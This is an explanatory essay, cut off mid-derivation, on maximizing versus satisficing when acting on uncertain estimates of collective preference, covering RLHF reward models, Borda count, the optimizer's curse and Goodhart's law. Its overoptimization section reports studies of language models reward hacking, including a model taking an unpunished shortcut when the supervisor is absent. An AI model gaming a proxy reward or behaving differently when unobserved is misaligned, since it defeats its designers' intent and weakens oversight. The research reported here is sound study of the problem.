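# Satisficing versus maximizing when acting on uncertain estimates of collective preference

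## What an estimate of collective preference is, and where its uncertainty comes from

A collective preference is a ranking or score of options for a whole group. An aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or the average of everyone's utility, produces it from the members' preferences. Planners, elected bodies and companies that train AI systems act on collective preferences but almost never know them exactly. They estimate them from surveys, elections or user ratings, and these estimates can be wrong.

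There are two broad ways to act on an estimate of collective preference. Maximizing means taking the option with the highest score, while satisficing means taking an option that reaches a set threshold, even if another scores higher. If the scores were perfect, maximizing would be hard to argue against. When they are doubtful, the top option may rank first because of an error, and an option that is decent under many versions of what the group might want could be the better choice. Whether it is better depends a good deal on how people estimate collective preferences and which errors affect the estimate.

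### From individual choices to one score

The most common collective score is average welfare, the mean of everyone's utilities, where a person's utility is a number for how good an option is for them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, justify using a weighted sum of utilities with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If the group's preference obeys the usual axioms of expected-utility theory, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is, then the group's preference must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not fix the weights, so counting everyone equally is an additional assumption, though a natural one.

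Most people find it much easier to pick the better of two options than to assign a calibrated utility to either, so preference data usually consists of pairwise comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. Developers fit a scoring function, the reward model, to many such choices and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

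The fit normally uses the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option y a score r(y) and predicts that a person picks y over z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two options with equal scores are each chosen half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-scored option is chosen 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Some authors multiply the gap by a factor η, the comparison sharpness, which sets how reliably a person's choice follows the difference in utilities. At high η people nearly always pick what is better for them, and at η near 0 they choose almost at random.

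The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score, even though members of the group disagree. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that if different people each follow a Bradley–Terry model with their own scores, their pooled choices need not follow any Bradley–Terry model. Fitting the model still produces scores. With unlimited comparisons and a free score for each option, these scores rank the options exactly by Borda count, a very old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the probability that a random member of the group prefers it to a random alternative.

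The proof is short, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give it in full. Write D for the distribution that supplies the options in the comparisons, and P(y over z) for the share of the group that prefers y to z. Fitting minimizes the loss

L(r) = −E[ P(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) ],

where y and z are independent draws from D. The derivative with respect to the score of one option y is

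∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · E_z[ σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z) ].

At the minimum the derivative is zero. The average win rate that the model predicts for y therefore equals the average win rate that y really has, which is its Borda count:

Borda(y) = E_z[ σ(r(y) − r(z)) ].

With the fitted scores held fixed, the right-hand side is a function of r(y) alone. This function is the same for every option and strictly increasing, so one option has a higher Borda count than another exactly when it has a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the central identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the result into the study of RLHF.

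When people always pick the option they like better, Borda count amounts to replacing each person's utility for an option with the option's percentile in that person's own ranking, and then averaging the percentiles, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show. This compresses very strong likes and dislikes, so Borda count can rank options differently from average welfare. Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Average welfare is 4/3 for both short and long and 1 for medium, yet medium has the highest Borda count. Whether this is a defect is debatable, since a compromise that nobody hates has some merit. But anyone who reads the fitted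 score as average welfare will conclude that medium has the highest average welfare, when it has the lowest.

Borda count also depends on which alternatives people happened to see. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large types of people disagree about two main options, and a third option occasionally appears in the comparisons. Raising the third option's share of the sampled options from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with infinitely many comparisons. Shirali and colleagues also used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people with no leaning. Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, although each group ranked it only second or third, while average welfare was highest for "not at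 all likely". A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner. The utilities come from a model of choice, not direct measurement, so the exercise is better evidence that the two scores can disagree than that either represents Americans' views correctly.

Sometimes no set of scores fits a group's preferences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe a group in which two-thirds prefer the first option to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each person's can be consistent. The Bradley–Terry model needs a score gap of log 2 to match a two-thirds win rate, so the gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2, but the gaps around any cycle add up to zero.

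### Where the estimate goes wrong

The most familiar source of error is having too few comparisons. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) find that the margin and connectivity of the data also matter. The margin is how far apart the true scores are, and options with close scores are easy to put in the wrong order. Connectivity is roughly how well the comparisons tie together all the options that the score will later have to rank.

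In a simulation of 16 items with known scores, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 points with 131,072. A second simulation altered the true preferences so that no Bradley–Terry scores could reproduce them. The fitted scores still converged on the same target, but the error in the probabilities fell only from 10.2 points to 6.6. Collecting more comparisons reduces sampling error but doesn't remove the error that comes from using the wrong model.

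Real comparisons also cover only some responses, prompts and people. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to extrapolate from rated responses to unrated ones, from selected prompts to new ones, and from the annotators to the much larger population of users. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on general-purpose instructions. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 82%, and the two least accurate models were trained on datasets that emphasize safety questions, which connect poorly to the test. Using a single function to score everything can also cause errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a result on linear reward models in which the fitted score reverses a preference shared by every annotator, because other comparisons dominate the fit.

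The people who answer may not resemble the people affected by the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The majority gains slightly, but low-income students lose advice that might have let them afford college.

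Besides the sampling fault, this story has a less obvious one, which is that income affects the answers but is not an input to the reward model. Even if the sample were perfectly representative and 80% of all students really did come from high-income families, the grant information would still lose four comparisons in five. Judged by average welfare, it should win if the gain to a low-income student is more than four times the annoyance to a high-income one, which seems very likely. Siththaranjan and colleagues call information that affects the answers but is missing from the model's inputs hidden context. It includes the annotator's identity, facts that annotators can see and the model cannot, random mistakes, and instructions that differ between batches of data.

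They measured the last kind in a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Their model outputs a spread of utilities for each response instead of one number, and this spread can also be used to choose responses more cautiously. When the model was trained on the helpfulness half alone, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in its estimated utilities, and hidden context accounted for the rest. The responses' share was 77% for the harmlessness half and 53% for the two halves together.

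If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, the fitted scores still rank the options by average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can recover that ranking in every case, even from unlimited comparisons.

The comparisons record which option a person picked but not how much the choice mattered to them. If two-thirds of a group pick y over z with probability 0.7 and the remaining third pick y with probability 0.1, the group as a whole picks y half the time, as would a group whose members were all indifferent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a utility gap of +0.85 and a probability of 0.1 to a gap of −2.20. The average gap is −0.17, so z is the better option for this group, but the pooled data cannot show this. Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem arises whenever the relationship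 between utility gaps and choice probabilities is nonlinear. Voting theorists measure the harm by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average welfare and the average welfare a rule delivers from limited information. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies this measure to preference training.

### One answer per person, and two

Datasets for RLHF usually do not record who made which comparison. In effect each answer comes from a new stranger. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what a 50/50 result can mean under those conditions. It fits a group whose members all waver, each leaning one way now and the other way a minute later. It fits a group with two equal camps that never change their minds. And it fits a group of people who have no preference and flip a coin because the form insists on an answer.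 Extra questions tell them apart:

| Group | Strangers who choose y over z | People who contradict themselves when asked twice | People who abstain if the form allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If each person answers only once, we can fill in only the "strangers" column, which is the same in every row. We therefore can't tell an indifferent group from an evenly split one, however many people answer.

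Asking the same person the question again fills in the next column. With answers coded as +1 and −1, lasting disagreement is measured by τ, the variance across people of the average answer each would give over many repeats. Saravanan and colleagues show that τ equals the covariance between two answers from the same person. Equivalently, τ/2 is the rate at which strangers disagree minus the rate at which people contradict themselves. In the group with two camps, the difference is 50% minus 0%, so τ = 1. In the other two groups, it is 50% minus 50%, so τ = 0. Repeats therefore distinguish the split group from the other two, but separating wavering from indifference requires a form with an option to abstain.

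The distinction matters because the right response depends on the diagnosis, and may be to average out the noise, serve the camps separately, or ask more questions. In simulations, a procedure with only anonymous single answers chose among these responses about as well as chance. When it also had repeated answers and abstentions, it reliably chose the right one. The simulations were built to satisfy the theory's assumptions. One of these, that a person's second answer is independent of the first apart from their stable taste, may not hold for real people. They remember what they said and like to look consistent, which would make a wavering group look more divided than it is.

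*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result under stronger assumptions. It represents each option as a vector of numerical features and each person as a vector of tastes, and a person's utility for an option is the dot product of the two. All taste vectors are assumed to have the same length. If the chooser can pose comparisons in every direction of this space, one answer per person is enough to find the average taste vector, and therefore the option with the highest average welfare.

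This is consistent with the impossibility results above because it assumes that all taste vectors have the same length, so nobody can care more strongly overall than anybody else. That assumption supplies much of the missing information about intensity. One would not want to make it in the Pell Grant case, where a minority cares far more than the majority does.

Even then, one answer per person gives only the average. In an example from Ge and colleagues, half the group has tastes close to some vector v and the other half has the opposite tastes, close to −v. Every comparison comes out 50/50, and every option has an average welfare of zero. But an option at right angles to v leaves everybody at about zero, while an option along v pleases one half and displeases the other. One answer per person cannot show which options are divisive, because the results are 50/50 whatever v is. Two different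 comparisons per person can, because in a split group a person's choice on one question predicts their choice on the other. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of tastes, given enough people. One graded answer, which records whether the preference is strong, almost always does the same. Their proof for two comparisons also holds when people sometimes answer at random.

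*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines two datasets with several human ratings per item and finds that the ratings often form clusters or fall at opposite poles, rather than scattering slightly around a mean. Treating all disagreement as noise would therefore miss real divisions among raters.

### Uncertainty about the group and disagreement within it

A statement like "we are unsure what people want" can refer to uncertainty about the group or to disagreement within it. Uncertainty about the group consists of the chooser's probabilities over what the group's preferences are, and a larger or better sample can reduce it. Disagreement within the group is the spread of preferences across people. A census that recorded everyone's utilities would eliminate the uncertainty but leave the disagreement unchanged.

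A point estimate, a single best guess of the collective preference, doesn't show how uncertain that guess is. Most reward models produce only a point estimate. *RewardUQ* (2026) criticizes them for ignoring the uncertainty that comes from limited feedback, and compares ways of adding an interval around the score. A common method is to train several copies of the reward model, or of its last layers, from different starting points. The more the copies' scores differ, the wider the interval.

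Measuring disagreement requires other data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the variance across several trained value estimators to represent lack of data, and the variance across several human ratings of the same action to represent variation among people. This separation is useful but imperfect, because if each person rates an action only once, the spread of the ratings mixes lasting disagreement with passing noise. Asking each person the same question repeatedly separates the two.

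The phrase "satisficing across the whole distribution" has the same ambiguity, and an option can do well on one reading and badly on the other. The distribution can be the chooser's uncertainty about what the group prefers. Satisficing then means choosing an option whose average welfare reaches the threshold under as many as possible of the preferences the group might have, and perfect knowledge would leave only one case to check. The distribution can also be the spread across people, which perfect knowledge would not shrink. Satisficing then means choosing an option that brings as many members of the group as possible up to a personal threshold.

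### A running example

A small example shows how the two differ. A chooser must pick one option for a group made up of a majority and a minority. Utilities run from 0 to 10. Option A gives each member of the majority 10 and each member of the minority 0. Option B gives everyone 7. Option C gives each member of the majority 8 and each member of the minority 4.

The chooser knows these utilities but not the majority's share of the group, p. The chooser's point estimate is p = 0.8, based on probabilities of 1/4 that p is 0.6, 1/2 that it is 0.8 and 1/4 that it is 0.9. Average welfare is 10p for A, 7 for B, and 8p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 4p for C.

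| Option | Each majority member | Each minority member | Average if p = 0.6 (probability 1/4) | Average if p = 0.8 (probability 1/2) | Average if p = 0.9 (probability 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 7.6 |

Uncertainty about the group is how much the averages vary across the three columns of averages. They vary most for A, by 3 points, and not at all for B. Disagreement within the group is the gap between the two columns for individual members, which is 10 points for A, 4 for C and zero for B. If a large survey established that p is 0.9, the average for A would be 9, but each member of the minority would still get 0.

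Comparisons alone could not have produced this table. If people always pick what is better for them, A beats B, A beats C, and C beats B, each with a share p of the choices. Borda count therefore ranks A first, C second and B last at all three values of p. Average welfare gives the same ranking when p is 0.8 or 0.9, but when p is 0.6 it gives the reverse, with B at 7, C at 6.4 and A at 6. Most real choosers would know less than the one in this example, because they would have to guess at the utilities as well as at p.

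## Maximizing the estimate, and why the winning option is overrated

A point-estimate maximizer chooses the option that scores highest on a single best estimate of the group's preferences. An expected-welfare maximizer works out how each option would do under every set of group preferences it considers possible, weights the results by their probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest average. People tend to call both "maximizing", but only the expected-welfare maximizer accounts for the uncertainty.

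In the running example they make the same choice. A scores highest at the point estimate of p = 0.8, with 8. Averaging over the three possible values of p gives A

(1/4)(6) + (1/2)(8) + (1/4)(9) = 7.75,

against 7.1 for C and 7 for B. The expected-welfare maximizer knows there is one chance in four that A is the worst of the three, and takes it anyway because A does so well in the other cases.

The two maximizers agree because each option's average welfare is a straight-line function of p, so averaging over p gives the same result as plugging in the mean of p, 0.775. A is best when p is above 0.7, and B is best when it is below. The two maximizers therefore disagree only if the point estimate and the mean fall on different sides of 0.7. If the chooser gave probability 0.6 to p = 0.8 and 0.4 to p = 0.5, the likeliest value would still be 0.8, but the mean would be 0.68. The point-estimate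 maximizer would stay with A, and the expected-welfare maximizer would switch to B, which averages 7 against A's 6.8. Averaging over uncertainty therefore sometimes produces a more cautious choice, but the rule includes no preference for caution or for sparing the minority members who get 0 under A.

### The optimizer's curse

So far we have taken the chooser's probabilities as given. In practice, scores come from noisy data, so picking the highest score favors options whose scores happen to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

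Suppose, in a variant of the running example, that p is really 0.7, so A and B are both worth 7 and C is worth 6.8. A survey estimates p at 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, which is right on average. If the survey gives 0.6, the chooser takes B and expects 7. If it gives 0.8, the chooser takes A and expects 8. The group gets 7 either way, but the chooser expects 7.5 on average. Over many surveys, the winner's score is therefore half a point too high on average, even though each option's score is accurate on average.

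Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short general proof. Let v be an option's true value and s its score, and suppose every score is unbiased. Call the option with the highest score w and the truly best option b. Then

s(w) − v(w) ≥ s(w) − v(b) ≥ s(b) − v(b).

The left inequality holds because b is at least as good as w, and the right one because w scored at least as high as b. The data don't affect which option is b, so s(b) − v(b) averages zero. The winner's score is therefore at least its true value on average, and strictly higher if errors sometimes put an option other than b on top.

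The size of the effect is easiest to find when n options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The probability that all n errors, measured in units of σ, fall below x is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and its mean is

∫ x · n Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the normal density. The integral has no convenient closed form for general n, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it for n up to about 200, and Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, supply a formula that works for much larger n.

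| Number of equally good options | Average overstatement of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of options, only about doubling from 10 options to 1,000. But the 3.24 standard deviations at 1,000 options is a lot if the scores are inaccurate.

The overstatement is largest when the options are equally good. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their 2006 paper, which had put the overstatements at 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error. The overstatement therefore shrinks more slowly as the true values move apart than the 2006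 paper suggested.

Shared errors also reduce this effect. If a survey overrates every option by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the winner is overrated no more than the others. Errors about the make-up of a group rarely affect every option equally. In the running example, overestimating p by 0.1 adds 1 point to A, 0.4 to C and nothing to B, so the option that depends most on the majority gets the largest boost.

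Taking the highest score can be reasonable even when that score is inflated. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, stresses that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate and that the choice itself may be fine. If ten options are equally good, picking the one with the luckiest score does no harm. The inflated number does harm when someone relies on it afterwards, for example to decide whether a programme is worth funding at all. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats the winner's inflated estimate and the regret from a wrong choice as separate problems, and finds that the best correction depends on which one the decision-maker cares about. The choice itself becomes less reliable when some scores are noisier than others.

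### Correcting the scores

The usual remedy is to treat each score as evidence, and combine it with a prior, meaning what the chooser believed about such options beforehand. If true values are normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the score s has a normal error with standard deviation σ, the expected true value given the score is

m + (s − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The fraction is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences. The correction shrinks every score toward the prior mean, and it shrinks noisier scores more.

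Suppose the prior has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Option A scores 9 with a standard error of 3, and option B scores 8 with a standard error of 1. Shrinkage keeps 4/13 of A's distance from the prior mean, which gives 5 + 4 × 4/13 = 6.2. It keeps 4/5 of B's distance, which gives 5 + 3 × 4/5 = 7.4. A point-estimate maximizer therefore chooses A, while an expected-welfare maximizer chooses B. If both scores had the same error and prior, shrinkage would change the estimates but not their order.

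When the prior and the error model are right, this removes the curse completely. The corrected value is the average true value among all cases in which the chooser would have seen exactly these scores. Because the choice depends only on the scores, the chooser picks the same option in all of those cases, and that option's corrected value is right on average, however many options the chooser searches through.

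For collective preferences there is a further wrinkle, because disagreement within the group makes scores noisier. Suppose a chooser who doesn't know the utilities in the running example asks a random sample of people to rate A, B and C. Everybody gives B a 7. Ratings of A are either 10 or 0, and with p = 0.8 their standard deviation is 4, compared with 1.6 for C. If the sample happens to match the population exactly, the raw averages are 8, 7 and 7.2 whatever its size. But their errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the corrected values differ. (The calculation uses the same prior as above for each option separately, treats the errors as normal and takes their sizes as known, which is a bit generous.)

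| Option | Raw average | Corrected, 5 people asked | Corrected, 20 people asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 6.67 | 7.50 |
| B | 7.0 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| C | 7.2 | 6.95 | 7.13 |

With five respondents, the expected-welfare maximizer chooses B, the option that nobody minds, but with twenty it goes back to A. The correction penalizes a divisive option only while there are few responses. Once the average is well established, the maximizer will accept any amount of disagreement among respondents.

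### Whether the model of the errors is right

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where its probability distributions come from. One answer is to estimate them from past cases. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested this at Meta, where teams run many randomized experiments on product changes and launch those that appear to work.

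In a simulation of 10,000 experiments with a correct prior, the uncorrected estimates of the winners were too high, while the shrunken estimates were right on average regardless of how strict the launch criterion was. Mudd and colleagues then tested several wrong priors. When the true effects included many more extreme values than the normal prior allowed, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction in the most extreme cases because it shrank real large effects too much. A hybrid version, which shrinks estimates less the further they are from zero, did better than the uncorrected estimates throughout.

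They also tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on fresh samples. Measured against the repeat results, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error of the uncorrected estimates by 12%, and the hybrid version reduced it by 21%. This is decent evidence that an imperfect prior can still help, but the setting was favorable because there were many similar past experiments to learn from and randomization kept the errors well behaved.

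Even with a good prior, an estimate can still be biased if the analysis leaves out unfavorable results. Mudd and colleagues describe a team that tests one change repeatedly, then estimates its effect from only the tests that met the launch criterion. Ordinary shrinkage doesn't fix this, since the analysis has to account for the missing tests. A planner creates the same problem by rewording a survey until their preferred policy wins and reporting only the last version.

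Estimates of collective preference are a harder case than Meta's experiments. A company can rerun an experiment to check the result, but pairwise comparisons leave out how much each choice matters to people, and repeating the same comparisons won't supply that information. More data did not correct Pukdee and colleagues' misspecified Bradley–Terry model, and a chooser who took that model as given would become very sure of a wrong answer. A maximizer with a correct model of its errors avoids the curse, but I don't expect most real choosers to have such a model.

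### How a proxy fails under pressure

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses it using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four ways a proxy can diverge from the true value.

- Selection on noise, or regressional Goodhart, is the optimizer's curse again. Part of a high score is luck, so the true value falls short of it. With normal errors that are independent of the true value, a higher score still means a better option on average, and pushing harder yields less than the score promises but never does harm.
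- Extremal Goodhart happens when the chooser reaches options unlike any in the data. If longer answers were better among the responses that annotators saw, a reward model may go on rewarding length far past the point where readers lose patience.
- Causal Goodhart involves a feature that goes along with quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
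- In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the proxy on purpose, as when a lobby floods a public consultation with identical replies.

Even plain noise becomes much more dangerous if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Very large errors are then rare but not negligible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a score that equals the true value V plus an independent error X, and a chooser that picks at random among options scoring at least t. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then as t grows

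E[ V | V + X ≥ t ] → E[V].

If the error X is heavy-tailed, the selected options are, in the limit, no better than options picked at random, because an enormous score most likely comes from a single enormous error. If X instead has a tail lighter than any exponential, as a normal distribution does, and the true value V has no upper bound, the expected true value of the selected options grows without limit.

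For example, suppose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and errors have the same distribution. The true value behind any score is then, on average, half that score. Now suppose that one score in a thousand has an error with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1.

| Score | Expected true value, ordinary errors only | Expected true value, one gross error per thousand |
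|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

This mixture of two normal distributions is not technically heavy-tailed, but it behaves much the same way over this range. An expected-welfare maximizer who knew about the gross errors would prefer an option scoring 4 to one scoring 8. But the errors are hard to discover, because a random check of 500 scores has a 61% chance of containing none, even though a search through 10,000 options will include about ten.

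Kwa and colleagues note that their chooser could also represent a satisficer, since it accepts anything above a cutoff. Satisficing therefore offers little protection if the cutoff is very high and applies to the untrustworthy score. They also prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty RLHF usually places on departing from a base distribution can fail.

### Measuring overoptimization

Gao and colleagues made the standard early measurement of how far a chooser can optimize against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with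 the highest proxy score.

With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Having fitted the best-of-n formula on n up to 1,000, Gao and colleagues checked it at n up to 60,000, and it held. By this formula the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

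Normal, independent noise can't explain the fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart. Heavy tails could also cause it, but when Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the score distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They suspect that the error depends on the true value. In one of their examples, the score is unbiased at every true value, but only mediocre options, with true values between −1 and 1, have any error. Nearly all of the very highest scores then belong to mediocre options with large positive errors. Something similar could easily happen in a divided group, where a contested option has a middling average and a noisy estimate.

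The experiment is old and used models from the GPT-3 generation. A single gold model stood in for people, and its labels were perfectly consistent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out any gap between the labels and what people want. With a real group, aggregating the preferences of people who disagree would add error beyond what they measured.

Later work suggests that the effect also occurs outside their setup. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds it in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

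Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that a fall in true reward is common but not universal. They prove that as selection gets stronger under best-of-n and related methods, the true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which of these happens depends on how the true reward varies with the proxy, so a chooser who can't measure the true reward at all can't tell where the turning point is, or whether there is one.

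*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) provides the most recent evidence, from a different setting. Çağatan and Zhao put language models into small text-based grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden one that tracks what the designer wanted. In a world where a shortcut goes unpunished if the supervisor is absent, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden one, without training on the task. When they trained open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, the gap widened. Larger models within that range, prompts to explore and finer-grained feedback all failed to close it. They attribute this to models settling early on a strategy that yields reward and never discovering the safer one, which is a different mechanism from choosing an option because chance inflated its estimate.

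One of their untrained models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed proper laps in a boat race where GPT-5-mini went back and forth over a single rewarding tile, so capable models don't always exploit a faulty reward. Since the hidden reward was a rule fixed by the designer, the results bear only indirectly on proxies for what a group of people wants. Still, they make it hard to argue that the problem Gao and colleagues measured was limited to the older models they studied.

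## Satisficing: its definitions and the arguments for and against it

Satisficing is a natural response when the top score is likely to be inflated, but authors use the word for several rules that can lead to different choices from the same options. At least one of these rules is a form of maximizing. The table lists them along with quantile maximization, a closely related rule that starts from a probability instead of a threshold.

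| Rule | What the chooser sets | What the chooser takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | A threshold | The first option found that reaches it |
| Expected-value satisficing | A threshold | Any option whose expected value reaches it |
| Probability maximization | A threshold | The option most likely to reach it |
| Quantile maximization | A probability | The option with the highest value at that point of its distribution |

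### Ending a search

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) describes a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as the lowest acceptable price. The seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, and takes the first one that reaches this threshold, which Simon calls the aspiration level.

Simon anticipates the objection that anyone would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. He replies that the seller may never have both offers at once, and that rating offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory can be a fair approximation if extra money matters much less beyond a certain point. Satisficing also greatly reduces the calculation needed. For two chess positions, Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves could go in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking only for clearly won positions, he could examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

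The aspiration level can change during the search. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes searchers who lower it after several options fall short. The paper reviews more than 60 years of research and concludes that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the chooser knows all the outcomes and their probabilities. When the chooser can't list the outcomes or can't compute the best option, satisficing can do very well.

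With known probabilities, the stopping rule can even follow from maximizing. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and each further look costs c. A searcher who already holds an option worth z gains, on average,

∫ (x − z)/10 dx from z to 10 = (10 − z)²/20

from one more look. Searching pays until this gain falls to c. If c is 0.45, the searcher should stop at the first option worth at least 7, and if c is 0.05, at the first worth at least 9.

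Stopping early also limits the optimizer's curse. Suppose again that true values and errors are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a searcher accepts the first option that scores at least 1. The searcher looks at about four options on average, and the accepted option has an average score of 1.83 and an average true value of 0.92. For a maximizer who compares 100 options, these averages are 3.55 and 1.77. The maximizer's estimate is more inflated, but the chosen option is still much better.

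The comparison reverses if one score in a thousand has a gross error, as in the earlier example. A maximizer who compares 10,000 options will then nearly always pick an option with such an error, which will be worth little more than a random one. The searcher still gets about 0.9, because only about one accepted option in 500 has a gross error. This advantage of satisficing depends on the threshold being modest.

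### Accepting whatever is good enough

Simon's rule doesn't apply neatly to the running example, where the chooser can see A, B and C side by side. The philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing in such cases too. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) illustrate his view with someone who sells a house for a large sum, knowing they could get a higher price for no extra effort. Slote held that this can be rational because the large sum is already good enough.

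Applied to expected average welfare, the rule allows any option whose expectation reaches the threshold. The expectations are 7.75 for A, 7.1 for C and 7 for B. A threshold of 7 allows all three, and a threshold of 7.5 allows only A. No option reaches a threshold of 8, so the rule can't guide the choice in that case.

The rule is also no more cautious about risk than ordinary maximizing. An option with a 70% chance of an average welfare of 10 and a 30% chance of 0 has an expected average welfare of 7, so it meets any threshold that B meets.

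### Maximizing the chance of success

Another rule picks the option most likely to reach the threshold. If W is an option's average welfare and t is the threshold, the chooser maximizes P(W ≥ t). To see that this is expected-utility maximization, define a step-shaped utility function

u(W) = 1 if W ≥ t, and u(W) = 0 otherwise.

Its expected value is

E[u(W)] = 1 · P(W ≥ t) + 0 · P(W < t) = P(W ≥ t).

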